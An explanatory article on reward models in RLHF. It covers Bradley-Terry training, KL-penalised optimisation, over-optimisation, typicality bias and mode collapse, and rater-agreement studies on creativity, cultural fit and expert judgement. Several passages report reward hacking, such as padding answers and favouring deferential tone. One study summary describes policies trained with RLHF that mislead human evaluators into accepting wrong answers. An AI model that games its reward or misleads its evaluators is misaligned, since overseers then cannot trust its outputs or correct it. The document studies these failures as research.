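# Why reward models miss creativity, cultural sensitivity and domain expertise, and what over-optimisation does with the gap

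## How a reward model learns from comparisons

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores responses to a prompt, usually with one number per response. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use reward models in place of people during training because training requires far more judgements than people could supply. The best-known procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the subject of Lambert's (2025) book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. People compare responses. Developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, then adjust the language model, called the "policy" at this stage, so that its responses score highly.

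Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and reward, so it needs a way to score each attempt. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as a reinforcement learning problem in which only the reward is missing. The situation is the text so far, the possible moves are the next tokens (words or fragments of words), and the effect of a move is known exactly, since the token is added to the text. A game of Go has a winner, and a program can check many mathematics answers against a known solution. Nobody has a comparable rule for scoring a helpful reply or a good summary, so developers have to infer one from data.

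### From comparisons to a score

A model already trained to follow instructions produces two responses to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. Lambert gives an example in *Lecture 2* of a course that accompanies the book. The prompt is a request for one sentence on why the sky is blue. One response explains that molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, while the other attributes the colour to light interacting with "the atmosphere and stuff". The rater picks the explanation about wavelengths. The dataset stores the prompt, both responses and the choice, but usually not the reason for it. The rater may have chosen on accuracy, tone or both, and only the pattern across many thousands of pairs can separate the two.

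Some developers ask raters for more than a single choice. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, raters ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, as Lambert recounts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. Other raters grade each response on a scale, say from 1 to 5, but developers most commonly discard the grades and keep only which response won. Meta used the difference between grades when it trained the reward model for Llama 2, but stopped doing so for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements.

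To turn choices into scores, developers rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response a score and assumes that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(score A − score B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose response A scores 3 and response B scores 2. The gap is 1 and e^(−1) is about 0.37, so the reward model predicts that a rater would prefer A with probability 1/1.37, or about 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Scores of 103 and 102 would also give 73%, because adding a constant to every score leaves the gap unchanged. A single score therefore has no fixed meaning on its own, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns against reading it as the probability that an answer is correct.

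A reward model is trained to score the responses people chose above the ones they rejected. For each pair, the training program computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. The penalty is about 0.31 if the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the other, and about 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. The program adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average penalty, usually in a single pass through the data because repeated passes lead to memorisation. The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that converts its internal state at the last token of the response into one number, the score. According to *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), both InstructGPT and an early Anthropic assistant used a score of this kind as their training reward.

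The formula is a fairly strong assumption about people. Lambert describes it in the lecture as a useful approximation that worked in early RLHF and stuck. *Lecture 8* of the same course goes further. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1947 that a single utility function can represent a person's preferences if those preferences obey certain axioms of consistency. Raters' preferences mostly do not. They drift during labelling, depend on context and framing, can be circular, and have several dimensions that the score reduces to one. The formula also does not distinguish between raters who all lean slightly towards A and a population in which about a quarter would always choose B, though either could produce the 73% in the example.

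### Kinds of reward model and how researchers test them

The model just described is a scalar reward model. It takes little compute to run, but *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that it doesn't explain why one response scores higher than another.

A generative reward model produces its judgement as text. In the simplest version, described in *GRAM* (2025), a language model reads the prompt and both responses and predicts a label for the better one. The probability of that label serves as a score between 0 and 1. More elaborate versions write an assessment before choosing. In *RightDiff*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to list the differences between two responses, derive criteria from the differences that matter, compare the responses on each criterion and then name the better one.

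A language-model judge is a general-purpose model that works from a prompt alone, with no special training for the task. Chen and colleagues treat judges as a separate family, while the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) counts them as the most common type of generative reward model. A developer can correct a trained reward model with new comparisons, but a prompted judge relies on whatever notion of quality it learned in its original training.

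Researchers usually test all three kinds by pairwise accuracy, the share of labelled pairs in which the reward model ranks the preferred response higher. Random guessing scores 50%. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), the first benchmark for reward models, gives each prompt a chosen and a rejected answer. In many pairs, the rejected answer has a subtle but checkable fault, such as a software bug or a false statement. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* uses 16,038 preference pairs from visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots, and a separate set of answers that a program can mark right or wrong.

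A reward model's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing which pairs it was tested on. Chen and colleagues report that SteerLM-RM, a scalar model with 70 billion parameters, scored 88.8% on RewardBench but 52.5%, barely better than guessing, on RM-Bench, which is designed to detect reward models that respond to style instead of content. Their own generative model averaged 81.1% over the two benchmarks, compared with 79.1% for the best scalar model and 79.6% for the best judge. This result is in tension with Lambert's remark that generative models tend to trail trained scalar models on such tests, but it does not settle the question, because Chen and colleagues were evaluating their own model and the judges they compared it with date from 2024.

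### Putting the score to work

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. A developer draws n responses to a prompt, scores them with the reward model and shows the user the one with the highest score. A developer can also collect the highest-scoring responses to many prompts and train the policy to imitate them, which is called rejection sampling.

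Reinforcement learning changes the policy directly. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards whatever scored well. Developers rarely let it chase the score alone. In the standard formulation, which Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, set out, training maximises

average score − β × KL(policy, starting model)

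KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution of outputs has moved from the starting model's, and β sets the penalty for each unit of divergence. The divergence is the average, over all possible outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio between an output's new and old probability, with each output weighted by its new probability.

*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* explains that the penalty strongly discourages outputs the starting model would never produce but does not oblige the policy to keep producing everything the starting model did. Suppose the starting model opens a story in ten equally likely ways and the trained policy uses only one of them. The divergence is log 10, about 2.3, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.23 points of score, and any larger gain outweighs the loss of the other nine openings. If the policy instead always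 used an opening to which the starting model gave a one-in-a-million chance, the divergence would be about 13.8, six times as much. This is a concern for creative writing because the policy is penalised less for dropping variety than for adopting something unusual.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), as Chen and colleagues use it, samples several responses to one prompt and converts each score into a relative one by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The update makes above-average responses more likely and below-average ones less likely. The KL penalty still applies.

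*From Coarse to Fine* (2026) applies the whole sequence to writing tasks. The researchers took writing requests with lists of requirements and treated the original response to each as the winner. To produce the loser, they removed some requirements from the request so that the resulting response would miss them. They fitted a scalar reward model to these pairs with the Bradley-Terry penalty, then trained a policy against it with GRPO on 13,221 writing instructions from real users. No rater had to compare the responses in these pairs. The pairs contrast how well the responses follow the request, which is part of good writing, but they give a reward model little signal about anything else.

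### Over-optimisation

Every method in this family assumes that a higher score means a better response, which is true only up to a point. Optimising too hard against a learned model eventually harms the objective that the model was supposed to represent, a problem that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) named overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the reward model's training data. Early in training, the policy writes the sort of text that raters compared, and the score tracks quality reasonably well. Strong optimisation then moves the policy towards text that was rare or absent in the comparisons, where superficial features can dominate the score.

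Overfitting is a different fault from over-optimisation. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples, so it does worse on new ones, and a developer can detect this by holding some data back. Lambert stresses in *Lecture 9* that under over-optimisation the score really does rise, even on held-back prompts. Suppose raters tended to choose longer answers because those answers were often more thorough. A policy that learns to pad its answers will pad them on new prompts too, and the reward model will score the padding highly every time. The policy has generalised, but the score no longer measures what people wanted. Detecting this takes fresh human judgement, or at least a different evaluator, because the same reward model will keep giving high scores.

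Padding of this kind is an instance of reward hacking, which means raising the score through a feature that does not make the response better. Researchers often use the term interchangeably with over-optimisation, but over-optimisation describes a training run in which real quality peaks and then falls. Lambert considers over-optimisation unavoidable in RLHF because the reward is itself a learned approximation. If so, the practical questions are how soon the decline begins and which qualities suffer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the first experimentally.

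### Turning creativity, cultural sensitivity and expertise into measurements

A rater who finds a software bug has a definite reason to reject an answer, but there is no equally firm test for creativity, and developers have sometimes used the word without defining it. The prompt for language-model judges in MT-Bench, a widely copied chat benchmark, lists "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail" as factors to consider, and Lambert's reproduction of the prompt includes no definitions of these terms.

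A workable test of creativity breaks it into originality, style and emotional effect. Raters can say whether a story avoids the expected plot, whether the prose has a distinctive voice, and whether the story moved them. A program can measure how rare a phrase is in other texts, which captures a little of originality but also gives nonsense a high score.

Cultural sensitivity means fitting a particular community's facts, norms, values and language. An outsider can look up the date of a festival in a reference work, but it is members of the community who know whether a guest may politely refuse food, how much weight advice should give to family duty, and which form of address suits an older colleague. Their answers may differ by age or region.

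A reply shows domain expertise if a qualified practitioner would accept it. Correct statements are not enough, because a reply about a medicine can get every fact right and still omit the question a doctor would insist on asking first. Some aspects of expertise can be checked against guidelines or statutes, but competent doctors and lawyers also disagree about some cases.

Even careful definitions of quality can leave out things like originality. In Chen and colleagues' training data, a difference between two responses counted as material if it affected factual correctness, valid reasoning or an explicit constraint in the prompt. Length, decorative formatting and filler were immaterial unless the prompt asked for them. This definition is a sensible guard against padding and suits medical or legal questions fairly well. Read literally, though, it gives no weight to one poem being more original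 than another unless the prompt asked for originality.

Creativity, cultural sensitivity and domain expertise are all partly matters of judgement, so pairwise accuracy on them measures how often a reward model agrees with a particular set of raters. Much of what the score means therefore depends on who those raters are. For example, a benchmark of condolence letters might use raters from only one country, or a benchmark of legal advice might use raters without legal training.

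## Theory: why a quality can drop out of the score and then out of the text

A reward model can lose a quality even when raters are careful and the fitting works as intended. Wang and colleagues argue that the model compresses the many features behind human judgement into one score that can reflect only a few, so very different responses end up with the same score. The features that remain, which they call "survivor features", tend to be easy to detect, such as length or a deferential tone. This hypothesis is about reward models in general and doesn't predict whether originality, tact or professional judgement will be lost. That depends on how often a quality decides a comparison, who the raters are, how difficult the quality is to produce and how hard the developer optimises.

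### Qualities that decide few comparisons

Suppose originality decides 5% of the comparisons in a training set, and qualities such as accuracy and clarity decide the other 95%. A reward model that ranks the 95% correctly but can't detect originality will get half of the rest right by chance. Its pairwise accuracy will be 97.5%, which most developers would be very happy with.

Blindness to originality also adds little to the training penalty. The penalty for a score gap of 0 is log 2, about 0.69, on each pair, so blindness on 5% of pairs adds about 0.035 to the average. Ordinary noise adds much more. If raters choose the better response only 73% of the time on the other pairs, even a perfectly fitted model has an average penalty of about 0.58 on those pairs. Learning everything about originality would therefore remove about 6% of the total penalty.

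In practice, a 2.5-point shortfall would be even harder to notice, because real accuracies are far below 97.5%. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) trained a standard reward model on helpfulness comparisons. It agreed with raters on 72.6% of test pairs, which leaves about 27 points of disagreement in which the shortfall would go unnoticed.

This argument assumes limited data or a limited model. A flexible enough model with unlimited comparisons would eventually learn any consistent effect, because doing so lowers the penalty a little. A set of 100,000 pairs would contain 5,000 decided by originality, which is plenty for learning something simple, such as whether a poem rhymes. Originality is harder to learn because it takes a different form each time. It might be an unexpected narrator in one story and a strange but exact simile in another.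 The question a good doctor would ask first also changes with the complaint. Rarity therefore makes a quality hardest to learn when the quality also takes many forms.

The reward model can also do worse than guess. If the more original response is usually a little less smooth, and the model has learned from the other 95% of pairs to favour smoothness, it will get most of the originality pairs wrong, though its overall accuracy could still be 95%.

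*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured a blind spot of this kind in a reward model that scores robots from camera images. The robot had to open the middle drawer. Most failed attempts achieved very little, but about a sixth of them opened the upper drawer instead. The reward model scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure about 85% of the time, but only about 54% of the time, close to chance, when the failure was opening the wrong drawer. Training against this reward model raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the wrong-drawer rate by 10.9. Training on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete raised the success rate by 13.9 points and left the wrong-drawer rate roughly unchanged. Any average can hide a weak subset in this way, including the average accuracy of a reward model that scores prose.

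### Raters who disagree

A quality can also lose when the reward model detects it perfectly well. Suppose one condolence letter follows the customs of a particular community and another is generic. Of the raters, 70% come from outside the community and choose the apt letter 20% of the time. The other 30% belong to it and choose the apt letter 90% of the time. The pooled share is

0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41

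and the score gap that reproduces this share is log(0.41/0.59), or about −0.36. The reward model does not know who is rating or who will read the letter, so the apt letter scores lower for everyone, including the people who would choose it nine times in ten.

The minority cannot fix this by being more certain. Even if its members always chose the apt letter, it would get 44% of the pooled choices and still lose. A rater who finds the generic letter insulting counts the same as one who finds it slightly flat, because each contributes one choice. The apt letter reaches 50% only when about 43% of the raters come from the community, so the result depends heavily on whom the developer hires.

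Siththaranjan and colleagues call this a case of hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but does not reach the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater followed. Their example is a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a subsidy for low-income students. Training on all users' pooled choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which spares the majority a small annoyance but means poorer students miss information they badly need.

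Their main theorem shows that a Bradley-Terry fit to pooled comparisons ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by their average probability of winning against the other options. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a score that can take any value for any response.

Borda count can override a majority. Add a third, clumsy letter to the example and change the raters. Now 60% rank the letters apt, generic, clumsy, while 40% dislike the unfamiliar customs and rank them generic, clumsy, apt. If each pair comes up equally often, the averages are:

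| Letter | Wins against the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Apt | 60% and 60% | 60% |
| Generic | 40% against apt, 100% against clumsy | 70% |
| Clumsy | 40% against apt, 0% against generic | 20% |

The generic letter gets the highest Bradley-Terry score, although 60% of raters prefer the apt letter to it. The generic letter leads by about 0.31, which corresponds to a prediction that 58% of raters would choose it over the apt one. Without the clumsy letter in the dataset, the apt letter would score highest. A culturally specific response that some raters rank last can therefore lose to one that nobody minds, partly because of which other responses were in the comparisons.

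Pooling is not always harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the fitted order matches the order of average benefit when the variation between raters is independent of the response and has the same distribution for every response. Variation from tired or careless raters may come close to this, but cultural disagreement does not, because it concentrates on particular responses. Borda count also gives less weight to extreme preferences than an average of benefits would, which Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge can be an advantage, since catering to whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous.

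Another theorem in the paper shows that no procedure can always recover the order of average benefit from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data. Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. In the example with three letters, the 60% could make the apt letter win by falsely ranking the generic one last.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect on a public dataset from Anthropic in which some raters judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. They gave the reward models pairs of replies to jailbreaks, prompts that try to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful reply higher for 3.7% of the prompts, while a model trained on both sets did so for 25.1%. The model trained on both also agreed with raters on helpfulness less often than one trained on helpfulness alone,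 at 68.2% against 72.6%. Pooling can therefore damage a real reward model on both counts, though the raters here differed in their instructions, not their cultures.

### Qualities the score omits

Training can reduce originality even if the reward model ignores it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when this happens. In its model, people care about several attributes and always want more of each. The attributes draw on a shared, limited resource, so once that limit is reached, any gain in one requires a loss in another. An optimiser then maximises a proxy that covers only some of the attributes.

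Their first theorem is that if the optimisation settles at a fixed point, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would increase the score, so the optimisation would not yet have settled.

Their example is a system that recommends online content, with four attributes whose squares may add up to no more than 100. Suppose the same limit applies to an essay's clarity, completeness, originality and cultural fit, none of which can fall below 0, and the essay's value is their sum. A draft that scores 2 each on clarity and completeness and 6.8 on each of the others has a value of 17.6. If we optimise only clarity and completeness, the essay's value rises at first and peaks at 20, when all four attributes are at 5. After that, originality and cultural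 fit lose more than clarity and completeness gain, and the essay ends with 7.1 each for clarity and completeness, 0 for the other two and a value of 14.1. The proxy, which measures only clarity and completeness, rises throughout. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found the same pattern in experiments.

Giving the omitted attributes a small weight in the score barely helps. If originality and cultural fit each count for a tenth as much as clarity and completeness, they end at 0.7 instead of 0, and the essay's value is 15.5. A reward model that has learned a weak preference for originality may therefore preserve only slightly more of it than one that has learned none.

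The theorem's conditions may not hold for prose. It applies only where one quality cannot improve unless another gets worse, and nobody has shown that language models write at that limit. Some qualities do conflict. A 300-word answer has no room for every caveat a lawyer would want, and a letter cannot be both formal and chatty. But a fresh image need not be longer or less clear than a stale one, and a mediocre draft can usually improve in several respects at once. The theorem also assumes that optimisation runs to its end, whereas developers stop training early and apply a KL penalty.

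Another theorem in the paper gives the conditions for unlimited harm. Roughly, pushing any attribute far enough must make the result either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough to outweigh all the gains. These conditions seem to fit expertise and cultural sensitivity better than creativity. Legal advice that omits a filing deadline can be worse than no advice, and a culturally insensitive condolence letter can give serious offence, but an unoriginal birthday poem is still usable.

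Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider two remedies. The first is for the optimiser to hold the omitted attributes fixed. This makes the proxy safe, but it requires some way to monitor qualities that nobody has specified. The second is for people to keep revising the proxy to cover whatever currently matters most. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this yields steady improvement if each revision comes soon enough and the optimiser does not waste resources. The closest equivalent in RLHF would be to collect fresh comparisons as the policy changes.

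### How optimisation enlarges a small gap

A score gap of 0.36 sounds harmless, and whether it is depends on the optimisation. Write ref(y) for the probability that the starting model gives to response y, and π(y) for the policy's probability. In these terms, the training objective of average score minus KL penalty is

Σ π(y) × score(y) − β × Σ π(y) × log(π(y)/ref(y))

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one response to another cannot increase the total. The value of a little extra probability, score(y) − β log(π(y)/ref(y)) − β, must therefore be the same for every response. Solving for π(y) gives

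π(y) = ref(y) × exp(score(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) contains a short proof that this maximum is unique. For any two responses, training multiplies their starting odds by exp(gap/β).

The first pair of condolence letters has a gap of −0.36. If the starting model writes each letter equally often, the trained policy with β at 1 writes the apt letter 41% of the time, exactly the pooled share. With β at 0.1, it does so 2.6% of the time, so it almost always writes the other letter even though raters were split 41 to 59.

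*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* draws a more reassuring conclusion from the same formula, that the penalty prevents mode collapse (the narrowing of a model's output to a few responses). Its reasoning is that the exponential is never zero, so every response the starting model could produce keeps some probability. The conclusion is true in the strict sense, but it is little help to a reader who would have to request forty letters to see one that fits.

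The formula also shows that a response can become more common without being anyone's favourite. Luo and colleagues use it to predict which failures training will spread: an outcome grows if it outscores the outcomes it competes with. The prediction held in all nine studies in which they tried the check, and for one task, stacking cubes, they made their predictions before training. Suppose a model writes three kinds of story, and the reward model ranks them in the right order:

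| Kind of story | Score | Share at the start | Share with β = 1 | Share with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original and well made | 2.0 | 10% | 23% | 71% |
| Tidy but clichéd | 1.8 | 30% | 58% | 29% |
| Muddled | 0 | 60% | 19% | almost 0% |

Moderate optimisation nearly doubles the number of clichéd stories, because they replace muddled ones. Stronger optimisation reverses this, but only because the reward model scores original stories 0.2 higher than clichéd ones. If both scored 1.8, clichéd stories would outnumber original ones three to one at every value of β, as they did at the start. A reward model whose scores don't depend on originality therefore preserves that ratio, and the writing becomes more conventional than the starting model's only if the score favours convention.

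### A bonus for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters supply the tilt. Psychologists have long found that people like what they have seen before, and that they judge easily processed text to be truer and better. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting preference for conventional text typicality bias. They measure how typical a response is by the probability that a base model, trained only to predict text, assigns to it, and write the score as

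score(y) = true quality(y) + α × log ref(y)

leaving out a noise term that cancels later. Substituting this into the formula for the optimum gives

π(y) ∝ ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality(y)/β)

Any positive α raises the starting probabilities to a power greater than 1, which makes common responses more common and rare ones rarer. Suppose three openings to a story are equally good and the starting model uses them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If α equals β, the power is 2. The squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing each by their sum gives new probabilities of about 66%, 24% and 11%. Weakening the KL penalty strengthens the effect, because a smaller β increases the power.

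This result depends on the openings being equally good. A less typical opening can still win if it is better, but the bonus increases the advantage it needs. With α and β both at 0.1, the 20% opening overtakes the 50% one only if its true quality is at least 0.18 higher, compared with 0.09 without the bonus. Typicality bias therefore does the most damage where many answers are about equally good, which Zhang and colleagues consider common in creative writing.

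Their main evidence comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people graded responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness grades and tested whether the more typical response got the higher helpfulness grade. It did more often than not, and a response one standard deviation more typical than its rival had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of getting the higher grade. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of 0.07. With all 28,283 pairs and a statistical adjustment for correctness, the estimates fell slightly, to between 0.46 and 0.49.

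Four other preference datasets support the same conclusion. Base models gave the preferred response the higher probability in 54% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. This evidence is weaker because the comparisons did not control for quality, and better answers may simply be more probable. One of the four datasets, UltraFeedback, also contains judgements by GPT-4 instead of people.

Even the HelpSteer result probably overstates the bias. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity, completeness or length, and a base model may well give clear, orderly text a higher probability. Part of α could therefore reflect a reasonable preference for better writing. The comparison also shows little about fiction, where correctness hardly applies.

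A larger problem is that the theory uses the log probability of the whole response, but Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log probability per token. Using 0.57 directly in the formula, with β at 0.1, would give a power of 6.7, enough to raise the most common of the three openings from 50% to about 97%. But for responses of 200 tokens each, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of about 0.003 on the total, so the power is 1.03 and the openings' probabilities hardly change. The HelpSteer data support a preference for typical text, but they do not show that it is strong enough to cause mode collapse.

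### Other explanations for the narrowing

Zhang and colleagues present typicality bias as a fundamental cause of mode collapse that even a perfect reward model would pass on, though they accept that flaws in the training algorithm contribute. Others attribute more of the collapse to the algorithm. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that with a weak KL penalty and equal rewards for correct answers, the target of training is concentrated on a few responses even if raters have no bias.

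*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards mode collapse to the goal of maximising the average score, with the KL penalty only counteracting it. This goal does not reward variety, because a policy that always tells the same excellent joke has the same average score as one that rotates among ten equally good ones. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that a rare success gets a larger reward than a common one.

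The stage of training at which diversity falls should help to separate these accounts, but the findings conflict. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates example responses, preserved diversity. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, then reduced it, as typicality bias would predict. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites later work in which diversity fell most during supervised fine-tuning for some models and during direct preference optimisation for others. Typicality bias therefore cannot fully explain why some models lose diversity before they learn from preferences. The same paper also reports that models can be more varied than the data they should match.

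Zhang and colleagues propose asking a model for several responses together with their probabilities. They report 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity in creative writing as when they ask for one response at a time. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that on questions with many valid answers, this did about as well as asking for all the answers, and sometimes worse. The gain shows that the trained model can still produce varied responses, but it doesn't show whether raters, the algorithm or the example responses caused the narrowing, because it would appear in all three cases.

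### What the theory leaves open

These arguments don't show how large the effects are in practice. Nobody can derive from theory the share of comparisons decided by originality, and most datasets do not record it. How raters split over a condolence letter depends on who they are, and how much clarity is lost to a fresh image depends on the writer. For typicality bias, the same published estimate can give a power of 1.03 or 6.7, depending on the conversion. These quantities have to be measured through studies of raters, tests of reward models and training runs.

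## Studies of raters: how far people agree on good writing, tact and expert answers

A reward model can learn about originality, tact or professional judgement only if raters' choices contain a consistent pattern. If raters agree only slightly more often than chance, even a perfect reward model will predict their choices poorly.

Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. If raters choose between two responses and both options are equally popular overall, a kappa of 0.08 means that two raters pick the same response 54% of the time. A reward model with no information about the rater does best by predicting the more popular response in each pair, which matches a single rater's choice at most (1 + √kappa)/2 of the time. That limit is about 64% for a kappa of 0.08 and 82% for a kappa of 0.41.

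Low agreement doesn't show what went wrong, and raters who agree may all be making the same mistake. In the condolence letter example, a rater from outside the community may not notice that a phrase is offensive, in which case the developer needs better-informed raters or should give raters more time. Two members of the community may know the custom equally well but disagree about whether to follow it. Giving them more information won't help, so the developer has to keep their judgements separate or decide whose should count. A language model may also write only generic letters, so that raters never get to choose an apt one. The developer then needs different letters rather than new raters.

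### Errors that raters miss

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) that crowdworkers can agree fairly well about factual errors and still overlook many of them. One group of crowdworkers marked 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten kinds of error, and another group graded the same texts for overall quality. Agreement on errors, measured by Gwet's AC1, a relative of kappa, ranged from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals to answer. Refusals lowered the overall grade most, and much more than factual errors did.

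Hosking and colleagues then instructed models to sound either assertive or cautious, and checked 300 examples of each kind of error themselves. The crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive responses. Ratings of assertiveness also correlated with overall quality grades at 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The researchers were not independent experts, since they knew what they were testing, but the result fits the explanation that checking a fact takes effort and a confident tone makes checking seem unnecessary.

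*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's errors harder to spot. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was correct, and saw a model's argument for one of them. Ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked. When the policy was trained against a general reward model, the readers' error rate rose from 40.8% before RLHF to 48.2% after, and the students' rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. Readers accepted 70.2% of wrong answers after training, up from 46.7%. The policy itself was hardly more accurate than before.

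The students' verdicts correlated at 0.63 with one another but at only 0.49 with whether the programs worked. A reward model that predicted these students' verdicts perfectly would therefore have learned some of their mistakes.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, casts doubt on the claim about training. They examined the code and found that it cut the passages very short before giving them to the policy. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model received no passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. When they supplied the full text, used a newer base model and prompted it to reason first, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with people.

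Their criticism does little to change the finding that the evaluators often made mistakes. Even before RLHF, readers who had the whole passage were wrong about 41% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, so reading one in full within the time limit would have required a speed of over 1,200 words a minute. The correct answers came from people who had no time limit, which suggests that the readers lacked time more than ability.

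Other questions require knowledge that raters cannot gain by spending a few more minutes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a study of biases in reward models, recruited 300 crowdworkers for each of its tests of length, jargon, flattery and list-like structure. It did not use crowdworkers for vagueness, because the questions often required specialist knowledge.

Some judgements may also be unstable. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 crowdworkers choose between pairs of responses from Anthropic's public dataset and then justify each choice while looking at the response they had picked. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected response instead. The crowdworkers noticed only 9% of these swaps, and often praised the response they had just rejected. This partly tests memory, because the page did not show the two responses side by side, and people can choose a text for a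 good reason and then forget its wording. More worryingly, their original choices matched the dataset's labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Wu also trained reward models on the same dataset after reversing some of the labels. Reversing 10% at random lowered pairwise accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, a drop few developers would notice. Reversing the 30% that were the closest calls removed nearly everything the model learned, while reversing the 30% that were clearest removed little of it. Originality and tact may well decide many close calls, so careless rating could weaken what a model learns about these qualities more than its average accuracy implies.

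### Psychiatrists with a shared rubric

Specialists should miss fewer errors, but they may still want different things from a response. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, asked three certified psychiatrists to grade 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health. The responses came from four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. The psychiatrists used eight five-point scales with a written description of every grade, after practising together for 90 minutes.

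Their agreement was poor. The main statistic was the intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of variation in grades that comes from real differences between the responses. Researchers conventionally call anything below 0.40 poor. The correlation ranged from 0.087, for how clearly a response acknowledged the limits of an AI system, to 0.295, for active listening. With all eight scales pooled, it was 0.269, so about 27% of the variation came from the responses and the rest from disagreement and measurement error.

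Averaging ratings from more psychiatrists would raise these figures. By the standard formula, reaching 0.75, which counts as excellent, would take nine psychiatrists per response, and 32 on the scale for AI limits. But an average is useful only if the raters are all trying to measure the same thing.

The psychiatrists apparently applied different standards when grading how responses handled AI limits. One gave a grade of 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, while another used 3, 4 and 5. In a later interview, the stricter one said that a high grade required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Their general priorities differed too. The lenient psychiatrist looked first for anything that could hurt the user, the strict one emphasised cultural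 context, and the third focused on whether the user would keep talking and seek help.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects coherent schools of practice rather than noise. The evidence is strong on AI limits, because anyone can check whether a response contains the reminder, but weaker on the other scales. Each psychiatrist graded each response only once, so nobody knows how often they would have disagreed with themselves. They explained their grades afterwards, and Wu's crowdworkers show how readily people can justify a choice they did not make. The paper is also inconsistent about whether a high grade for potential harm means more harm or less, so those grades are hard to interpret.

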